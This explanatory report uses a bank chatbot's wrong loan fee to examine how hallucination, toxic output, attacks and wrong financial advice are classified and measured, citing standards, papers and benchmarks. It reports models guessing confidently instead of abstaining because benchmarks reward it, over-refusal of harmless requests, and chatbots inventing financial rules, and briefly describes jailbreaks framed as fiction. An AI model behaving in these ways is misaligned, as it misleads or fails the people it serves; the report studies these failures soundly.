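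ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards and calls their causes functional insufficiencies. Some are insufficiencies of specification. The standard's 2021 draft gives the example of a car that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the requirements. Others are performance insufficiencies, where the requirement exists but the technology can't always meet it. An insufficiency becomes dangerous when combined with a triggering condition, such as low sun.

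ISO says these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. It also has separate standards for different causes. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies (including those of AI algorithms), and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on the car's security. In the bank's loan-fee cases, the guess clearly corresponds to a functional insufficiency and the attack to a security attack, but the match isn't exact because a clerical error in a document isn't an electronic fault.

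The idea fits a hallucinating model well in several respects. No component has failed, and the wording of a question can be the triggering condition. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems to be steering itself. A customer who trusts what a fluent chatbot says about a fee makes a similar mistake, and the bank can foresee it.

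ISO 21448's remedies can also work for language models. They include modifying the system, restricting what it does and handing control to a person. The bank's chatbot could insert fees from a table instead of generating them, refuse to discuss complicated loans, or pass questions about them to staff. ISO also expects manufacturers to test both known and unknown hazardous scenarios and to keep watching for problems once the vehicle is on the road.

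The standard applies only to road vehicles, and specifically to functions that depend on sensors and processing algorithms for awareness of their surroundings, so a bank can borrow the concept but can't claim to comply. The randomness of a language model's answers also makes the concept harder to apply. A tester who finds that low sun hides pedestrians can recreate the low sun, but repeating a customer's question may not reproduce the wrong fee. The bank would have to ask each question many times and treat the error rate as the insufficiency, which is possible but expensive across everything a customer might ask.

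ISO accepts that a functional insufficiency could be seen as a design fault. It still keeps the two categories separate because the measures that address functional insufficiencies differ from those in ISO 26262, so in effect it classifies failures by their remedy.

### Three tests on one wrong fee

The definitions so far suggest three tests for classifying a failure. The intent test is based on whether someone meant to cause harm. Deliberate action alone is not enough, because the bank deliberately put the chatbot on its website without meaning harm. The property test is based on what was lost, such as reliability or integrity, and the remedy test on which measure would have prevented the failure.

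| Test | Model's guess | Clerical error | Attacker's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No harm intended, so reliability or safety | No harm intended, so reliability or safety | Harm intended, so security |
| Property | Reliability; integrity only if it includes the truth of new answers | Reliability; integrity under some definitions | Reliability and integrity |
| Remedy | Check the answer | Check the document or the answer | Restrict who can edit the document, or check the document or the answer |

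The tests agree best on the guess. Only the broad reading of integrity would make it a security failure.

They differ most on the clerical error. It can't be a security failure under the intent test, but it can be under the property test, because the fee document is no longer accurate and ISO/IEC 27000 counts accuracy as part of integrity. Under the 2004 taxonomy, the system lost integrity because the employee's change was improper, but not in the sense that matters for security, because the employee was authorised to edit the document.

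ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary adds to the confusion by defining integrity in two ways. Data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation, and a system has integrity if it is accurate and complete. By these definitions, the bank's document still has integrity as data after the typing mistake, but the chatbot that relies on it lacks integrity as a system.

The intent test settles how to classify the attack. The property test puts the same event in more than one category, because the customer has received incorrect service, which makes the chatbot unreliable as well, and she has lost money, which may also make it a safety failure. The property test also depends on definitions that standards bodies haven't agreed on, which makes it the least useful of the three for a bank that needs a quick decision.

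An example from computer networks shows how the remedy test can separate accidents from attacks. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) imagine Alice sending Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the message. Bob recalculates it, and if the two codes differ, noise has probably changed something. An attacker, Eve, can get past the checksum by changing the message and calculating a new code to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates with a key that only she and Bob have.

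The bank could attach an authentication code to its fee document each time an employee approves a new version. An intruder without the key then couldn't change 300 to 30 unnoticed. The code wouldn't detect the clerical error, because the bank would calculate a valid code for the wrong figure. It also wouldn't detect the guess, because the document is unchanged. If the code would have prevented a failure, that failure was probably an attack or accidental damage to the file.

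Other measures reveal much less about the type of failure. Suppose the bank checks every fee in an answer against a separately protected price list. That catches the guess, the typing mistake and the intruder's edit. The bank then can't use the remedy test to identify the type of failure, but the test still helps with the bank's original question, because whoever maintains the price list can deal with all three causes.

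The intent test also has a practical weakness, because the bank often has to act before it knows the intent. The log might show that an employee's account changed a fee from 300 to 30 late on a Friday afternoon. A tired employee, a resentful one and a thief with a stolen password would all leave the same record. The bank should correct the fee and warn customers before it finds out who changed it.

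### Separate definitions or a shared process

Lin and colleagues, three researchers at Ohio State University, propose separating AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. One of their examples of a safety problem is a user relying on wrong medical advice that a language model gave because of limits in its training data. For chatbots, they also class hallucination and toxic output as safety problems, and prompt injection as a security problem.

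They argue mainly on practical grounds that engineers need different tools for accidents and for adversaries, so confusing the terms can misdirect money, research and regulation. The network example supports this, since a checksum is the wrong tool against Eve. They object to documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) using "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use.

But information security also covers accidents, so the boundary Lin and colleagues draw around AI security doesn't match the one that information security auditors use. If a bank employee accidentally emails the customer list to a stranger, the leak falls under ISO/IEC 27001 but outside their definition.

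Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, start from a different contrast. Safety, as they describe it, traditionally concerns harm that a system does to the world around it, while security concerns harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. In the attack on the fee document, the intruder harms the bank's system, which is a security failure, and the system then misleads the customer, which is a safety failure, so the bank doesn't have to choose one label for the whole attack.

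They also describe a difference in how specialists calculate risk. Safety work often estimates an average over the situations people are likely to meet. If x is a question, P(x) its probability and L(x) the loss from the answer, the aim is to make the expected loss small:

expected loss = Σ_x P(x) · L(x)

Security work looks at the worst case, max_x L(x), because an attacker chooses the question. Suppose one odd wording always makes the chatbot answer "£30", and one customer in 10,000 happens to use it. This hardly affects the average error rate, but someone who knows the wording can get the false answer every time, save it, and demand that the bank honour the lower fee.

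Qi and colleagues want risk management to explicitly consider both safety and security, however people define them, because they have seen people neglect one while focusing on the other. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling makers of medical devices to consider cybersecurity, although the makers already had to manage safety risks. In a technical report on one family of language models, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for the word "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on the models. Translation can also confuse the two ideas, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both.

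The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lin and colleagues cite the earlier paper with approval and also call for unified risk management, but they put more weight on getting the labels right first, while Qi and colleagues care more that nothing is left out. Qi and colleagues' priority seems wiser for the bank, because the Friday afternoon edit needs a response before anybody can label it. A shared process should still keep separate targets, because a security team that judged the chatbot only by its worst answer might never approve it, and a team that looked only at averages would miss the customer with the odd wording.

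### Whether hallucination is a safety or a reliability failure

Once the bank has ruled out an attack, it still has to decide where hallucination belongs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) puts it under safety, together with bias. The framework is for AI agents and comes from researchers at the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. Its examples include a research agent that writes a medical report with invented numbers and an agent that rejects job applicants from a protected minority. The framework counts financial loss as harm, so the customer's £270 surprise would qualify.

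They start with harm because an agent can pass a mistake from one component to the next. A made-up number may do no harm in a draft, but it can cost money once another program acts on it. Their section on terminology defines safety broadly, to include harm from attacks as well as from honest errors. They later say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. That suits a study of how attacks lead to harm, but it does little to help a bank assign work.

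The data they released also covers mostly attacks. It has 10,796 records of an NVIDIA research assistant, split into a security half and a safety half. By their description, only about 400 of the runs were benign, and even the safety half consists mainly of attempts to provoke harmful content. A bank could learn much more from it about how an agent behaves under attack than about how often an ordinary question produces an invented fee.

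The argument for treating hallucination as a reliability problem is that a hallucination is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone. If a student writing an essay asks a chatbot about the loan fee and it wrongly answers "£30", nobody loses money, but the chatbot has still failed at its task. ISO/IEC 22989 supports this view. Its discussion of reliability includes the expectation that an AI system will provide its predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly". NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to its framework, links confabulation to both the "safe" and the "valid and reliable" characteristics.

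Yet a proposal for a new specification from the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 22989 says that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), distinguishes reliability assessment from testing, which compares outputs with the expected ones. Reliability assessment uses records of failures to estimate how long a system will run before it fails again.

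The result depends on what those records include. Suppose the chatbot answers 500 fee questions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and 2 per cent of the answers are wrong. If each wrong answer counts as a failure, the mean time between failures is 2.4 hours. If only crashes count, it might be several months. The specification could still settle what counts as a failure, since it was at the working draft stage in May 2026 (ISO/IEC project entry, 2026).

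Toxicity and wrong advice fit less well under reliability than hallucination does. Abuse is objectionable mainly because it harms people, and a recommendation to cash in a whole pension may contain no false statement. Safety describes both better, if harm includes distress and financial loss. The bank can reasonably treat hallucination as a matter of both reliability and safety, and measure different things for each. Ten wrong fees a day is a reliability figure. To judge safety, the bank also has to find out how many of those ten customers went on to borrow and what the mistake cost them.

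## Hallucination and toxic output: what counts and how each is measured

Before the bank can report ten wrong fees a day, somebody has to decide which answers are wrong, and compared with what. A chatbot's answer can disagree with the world or with the document the bank supplied, and the two don't always go together. Take the loan that costs £300:

| Fee in the bank's document | Chatbot's answer | Agrees with the document | Agrees with the real fee |
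|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | £30 | No | No |
| £30 (typing error) | £30 | Yes | No |
| £30 (typing error) | £300 | No | Yes |

The case in the last row can happen if the model learned the right fee from an old web page during training. The customer gets a correct answer, but the bank still has reason to worry because the chatbot may also depart from the document after the next price change.

Researchers often call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. As an intrinsic example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only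 one. They also asked for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. These errors are extrinsic and cannot be detected from the prompt alone.

The middle row, where the chatbot repeats a clerk's mistake, is the hardest to label. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as confident but untrue answers from a model. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai, defines them as false information that a language model outputs. Both definitions would include the repeated mistake. But *Innovation* (2026) uses a theoretical framework in which a fact is anything the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so it could repeat Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating.

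The practical course for the bank is to count the middle row as a wrong answer but log it as a source error, because the model's answer matched its document and a better model would have produced the same figure.

NIST uses "confabulation" for hallucination in general, but *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it only for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next, like the three birthdays.

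### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. They show that the first stage, pretraining, leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their proof compares producing sentences with judging them. Anyone with a language model can use it as a judge, by accepting a sentence if the model gives it a high enough probability and rejecting it otherwise. Suppose the judge faces a pile that is half true statements and half random errors. Its mistakes on that pile put a floor under the model's own errors:

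rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

The full version subtracts two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The second is small when the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species she has seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that her next sighting will be a species new to her. Facts that appear only once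 in the training text likewise indicate how many are missing from it.

This suggests that a model should do better on the national rules for pensions, which thousands of web pages repeat, than on one bank's loan fee. But it doesn't explain why models are notorious for inventing references, even though many web pages repeat the details of books and articles. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

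The estimate also applies only to pretrained models. Developers then train these models further, partly to reduce hallucination, and could in principle teach them to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The better-known half of the argument is about why that hasn't happened.

### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found this kind of scoring in nine. The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance. Under the usual scoring, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

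The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the *Nature* version.) A model that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6 of a point by answering. At 90 per cent it expects to gain 0.6.

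Suppose the bank tests two chatbots on 100 pension questions. If they answered every question, both would get 90 per cent of the 70 easier ones right and 40 per cent of the 30 harder ones. One chatbot answers all 100, while the other declines the 30 harder ones.

| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
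| Declines the hard questions | 63 | 7 | 30 | 63 | 42 |

On an ordinary leaderboard the first chatbot scores 12 points higher, although it would mislead more than three times as many customers. Something similar happens with real models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

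The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. If a false pension figure does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the penalty should be 9 and the threshold t should be 0.9. A bank can estimate this ratio for its own customers, but the designers of a general benchmark can't, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

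### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. With ordinary scoring this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer watching the leaderboard would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models too.

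The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the double check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Results for smaller models are less encouraging. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20 per cent of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of questions declined by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

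Moon also tested whether the models responded poorly to the threshold because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. The test gave them a candidate answer with its probability of being correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They still scored only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means no response to the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models may well do better, as the four in the *Nature* study did to some extent.

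*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that wording matters when a model is instructed to abstain below a given confidence. A prompt written for GPT-4o failed on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Other prompts worked much better on the same model. A bank that puts a confidence rule into its chatbot's instructions therefore has to test the exact wording on the model it uses, and test again after changing either.

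A more basic objection is that a penalty gives a model a reason to decline but no way of knowing when to. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule. A model that is 95 per cent sure of a wrong answer about a fee will still give it at any threshold below 0.95. Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, using a separate program to compare a corrected confidence score with t. This worked fairly well when the correction came from the same set of questions, but on a different set it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the plain "I abstain" line.

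Customers don't state penalties either, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, and penalises errors without stating the penalty in the prompt. The products receive only the question and the retrieval instructions. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The resulting score is closer to what a bank's customers would experience.

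The arithmetic of the guessing argument is sound. The claim that leaderboards explain what models do is weaker, because competing developers face much the same leaderboards, yet their models differ widely in how often they guess.

### Reading a hallucination rate

The best current evidence of those differences comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, law and health (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model has no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

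The firm defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is calculated only over the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer or giving a nearly correct one. Because the formula leaves out correct answers, a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false.

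These are the rates for leading models in autumn 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 17 November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | 17 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 28 October |

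The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude and Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). High is the top setting available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate from 92 to 51 per cent. Two months later the rate rose to 59 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model scored higher on the firm's overall index.

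A model with a lower rate can still make more errors. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 8. Its rate is 60 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. Another model gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and declines 45. Its rate is 25 per cent, or 15 of the 60 it didn't get right, but it made more errors than the first model and answered half as many questions correctly.

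Real results show the same pattern. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had 36 per cent accuracy and a score of 4.8 on the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore answered about 31 questions in 100 wrongly, which is roughly 49 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67 per cent accuracy and an index of 43. It answered only about 24 in 100 wrongly, but that is about 73 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm has revised the test since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model evidently answers many more questions correctly and is more likely to guess when it can't.

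The lowest rate on that September list was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

The bank should therefore ask for the whole breakdown of answers. AA-Omniscience rates show how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, which is useful to know about a chatbot whose documents have gaps. They don't predict how many customers will get a wrong fee, because the test's questions are deliberately hard and the bank's chatbot, unlike the models in the test, can consult the fee document.

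### Scoring toxicity

A document listing fees can't show whether a sentence is abusive, so toxicity tests rely on people's reactions, either directly or through software that predicts them. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* lists the toxicity test RealToxicityPrompts among hallucination benchmarks, but the two need separate tests because a chatbot can insult a customer while quoting the right fee.

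Software that measures toxicity is usually a classifier, a program that scores a text between 0 and 1. For years the standard one in research was Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score estimates how likely a reader is to see the text that way, so 0.8 means that about eight readers in ten would. It measures agreement among readers rather than severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

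RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective to score the toxicity of text from the language models of the time. Each model continued about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, 25 times each. One measure was the chance that at least one of an opening's 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, this happened with about half of the openings that were not themselves toxic.

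That sounds alarming, but 25 attempts are a lot. If each continuation has a probability q of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − q)^25

and this reaches 50 per cent when q is only about 2.7 per cent. Prompts differ, so the calculation is a simplification. It still shows why a toxicity figure means little without the number of attempts behind it. A bank whose chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day may care about very rare outputs, while one customer will see only a few answers.

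The test is now mostly of historical interest, because developers train chatbots to hold conversations and avoid abuse, and few customers ask one to finish a sentence from a web page. Developers' reports have largely replaced it. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI gave separate scores for categories such as hate and harassment. Each score was the share of answers that an automated grader did not judge unsafe. OpenAI also added harder conversations with several turns, because recent models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. Such reports are more relevant to a bank, but the developer chooses the prompts, the policy and the grader. The scores also apply only to the version tested, and a change to a chatbot's standing instructions can quickly alter its tone.

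### Ordinary prompts and attacks

A toxic answer is an output failure in the strict sense only if nobody attacked the model, as when a user politely asks about fees. A toxic answer that a user worked for an hour to obtain is a different kind of failure, so test designers try to keep the two kinds of prompt separate.

WildJailbreak, a dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues released in 2024, does this by classifying each request as harmful or harmless and, separately, as plain or adversarial in form. A plain harmful request might openly ask for an insulting message about an ethnic group, while an adversarial version might ask for a play in which a villain delivers that message. The dataset also includes harmless requests in adversarial form, such as a genuine request for help with a play, so that developers can check whether a model is reacting to a request's content or only to its form.

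In October 2025 the industry consortium MLCommons compared models' answers to hazardous prompts with and without jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety training. With jailbreaks, text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The hazards went well beyond abusive language, so the figure isn't a toxicity rate. A single score that mixed prompts with and without jailbreaks would depend mainly on how many jailbreaks the tester had included.

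The bank's log won't show which prompts were attacks. If a customer angry about a £300 fee swears at the chatbot and it swears back, that is an ordinary failure, because the customer wasn't attacking it. A customer's request for a rude poem about the bank is somewhere between ordinary use and an attack.

### Disputed judgements

Human raters are the usual check on a classifier, but they disagree. If two out of five raters find an answer offensive, a majority vote makes it acceptable, an average gives it 0.4, and a rule that counts any objection makes it toxic. None of these is the correct method, but a majority vote is particularly risky when the remark concerns a minority, because the people best placed to recognise the insult may be outvoted.

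Classifiers and human raters can both mistake quoted abuse for toxic output. Suppose a customer receives racist messages in the reference field of bank transfers and asks the chatbot how to report them. A helpful answer may need to repeat the words. A classifier that reacts to individual slurs will score that answer as abuse, and a rater who sees it without the question may do the same. Medical answers can be misjudged in a similar way, because a plain explanation of a sexual health symptom uses words that would be crude elsewhere.

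The best documented of these disputes is about dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a bias the classifiers had learned from human labels. When the researchers drew raters' attention to the dialect, the raters became less likely to call such tweets offensive, so at least part of the bias came from how the rating task was set up.

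Optimising a model against a flawed score can cause new problems. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found that simple methods sharply reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective, but also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After the strongest interventions, human raters often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores, which were mostly false positives.

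Another problem is that when abusive answers are rare, most of the answers a classifier flags can be acceptable. Suppose 50 of the bank's next 100,000 answers are abusive, and a classifier catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 1,045 answers, of which only about 4 per cent are abusive. If the bank blocks them all, it will stop 45 abusive answers and withhold about 1,000 acceptable ones.

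### The cost of refusing too much

Those 1,000 customers have run into over-refusal, where a system declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A test that counts only toxic answers will miss it. Similarly, a model can avoid hallucination by declining every question.

XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It pairs them with 200 prompts that a model should refuse. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts. A bank's chatbot would make the same kind of error if it gave a crisis line number to a customer who asked how to kill a direct debit.

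A larger test, OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), contains 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. Among the models tested, those that refused more toxic requests generally refused more harmless ones too, although the trade-off differed between models. The bank should ask a supplier for both refusal rates, measured on the same model version and settings, because a supplier can improve either one by making the other worse.

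Over-refusal affects some customers more than others. If the filter is harsher on some dialects, customers who speak them will get fewer answers about their own money. The chatbot may also refuse to discuss racist messages with the woman reporting them, which is arguably worse than quoting a slur in its answer.

The bank can measure hallucination against its own records. The loan costs £300 whatever the customer's age, and anyone who doubts the chatbot's figure can look it up. The bank has no such record for tone, and what counts as toxic depends on the audience. A joke that suits an app for young traders may be insulting in a letter to a widow about her husband's account, and a bank in another country may set different limits. Before it can measure toxicity, the bank has to write down what its chatbot must not say, and to whom.

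## Wrong advice: what makes it wrong, and how chatbots do on money questions

Whether advice is right also depends on who is asking. A bank's chatbot can quote the same fee to everyone, but a recommendation that helps one customer may harm another. Four faults can make advice wrong: a false fact, a missing warning, a recommendation that doesn't suit the person, and more confidence than the chatbot's information supports.

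Suppose a customer has £2,000 in the bank, owes £2,000 on a credit card that charges 24 per cent a year, and is £2,000 behind on his rent. He tells the chatbot this and asks which debt to pay first. The chatbot recommends paying the card. It says that the card charges interest and the arrears don't, so clearing the card will save him about £480 over the next year.

If he follows that answer, he may lose his home to save £480, because his landlord, unlike the card company, can go to court to evict him. Yet every factual statement in the answer is true, and paying the most expensive debt first is a common rule of thumb. According to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, some models gave this kind of advice in a test by the British software company Saturn, putting the highest-interest debts ahead of priority bills such as rent and council tax.

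| Fault | How the chatbot could commit it here |
|---|---|
| False fact | It states that a landlord can't evict a tenant over arrears |
| Missing warning | It compares the interest correctly but leaves out the risk of eviction |
| Unsuitable recommendation | It mentions eviction and recommends paying the card anyway |
| Misplaced confidence | The customer mentions only the card, and the chatbot calls paying it "definitely" right without asking what else he owes |

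The answer about the £480 has the middle two faults. Misplaced confidence can occur even when the recommendation is right. Paying the card is sensible if the customer has no arrears, but the chatbot had no information about arrears.

### Suitability

Regulators require human investment advisers to recommend only what suits the client, a duty called suitability, so the adviser must first learn the client's circumstances. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) explains that the adviser must assess both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it. Willingness covers the client's attitude and objectives. Capacity depends on resources, how long the money can stay invested and how soon the client may need it. A client who enjoys risk lacks the capacity for it if she needs her savings for a house deposit next spring.

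The suitability of a recommendation depends on what the adviser knew, or should have found out, when giving it, regardless of whether it later makes or loses money.

Chatbots sometimes ask about the user's finances. In 2026, Which? asked five free AI tools how much it could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit. Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, asked only about salary at first.

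NYU Stern notes that AI models easily pass the first two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, a qualification for investment professionals. But customers' questions often lack the facts needed to answer them, which exam questions normally include. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions with necessary information missing, and they often answered anyway. Models built for finance guessed less but still struggled to identify what was missing. The questions were multiple choice, so the same models might behave differently in conversation.

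### Saturn's 57 per cent

In September 2026 Saturn reported in *Artificial Authority* that AI models make mistakes on 57 per cent of financial questions. The company's own team put 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax and debt to 18 models, five times each, and collected 10,890 answers. The 57 per cent figure leaves out one retired model.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It serves more than 750 financial advice firms (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*), and those firms may gain clients if people stop trusting free chatbots. Saturn also planned to launch a new AI product in September, the month it published the test, according to a July report (Baxter, 2026, *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system*). Its chief executive has called on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator,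 to regulate AI.

Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline required for that question. Small error rates therefore add up within one answer, as they do over 50 fee questions. A chatbot that gets each required point right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 43 per cent of questions with 8 points and 12 per cent of those with 20. Saturn reported the same pass rates for all questions and for the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. The figures of 8 and 20 points are invented, but they show that a chatbot could get nine points in ten right and still do as badly as Saturn reported.

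Even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, the models passed only 54 per cent of the time. The marking probably explains much of this, since the models are unlikely to know the basics of personal finance so poorly. Randall's breakdown of the failures also suggests this. The last column below converts the breakdown into shares of all answers, assuming that each failed answer has one type of failure.

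| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other types | 36.1% | 20.6% |

If Saturn had passed the answers in the first two rows, the failure rate would have dropped from 57 to about 25 per cent. That would have been too lenient, because an omission can be the most harmful flaw in an answer, as it was for the man with rent arrears. But the 57 per cent figure does not mean that most answers contained a falsehood.

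Some of the falsehoods were serious. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver £17,500, and a Claude model invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday wouldn't affect their credit score.

The results also varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Failed, all questions |
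|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | 39% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna | 58% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |

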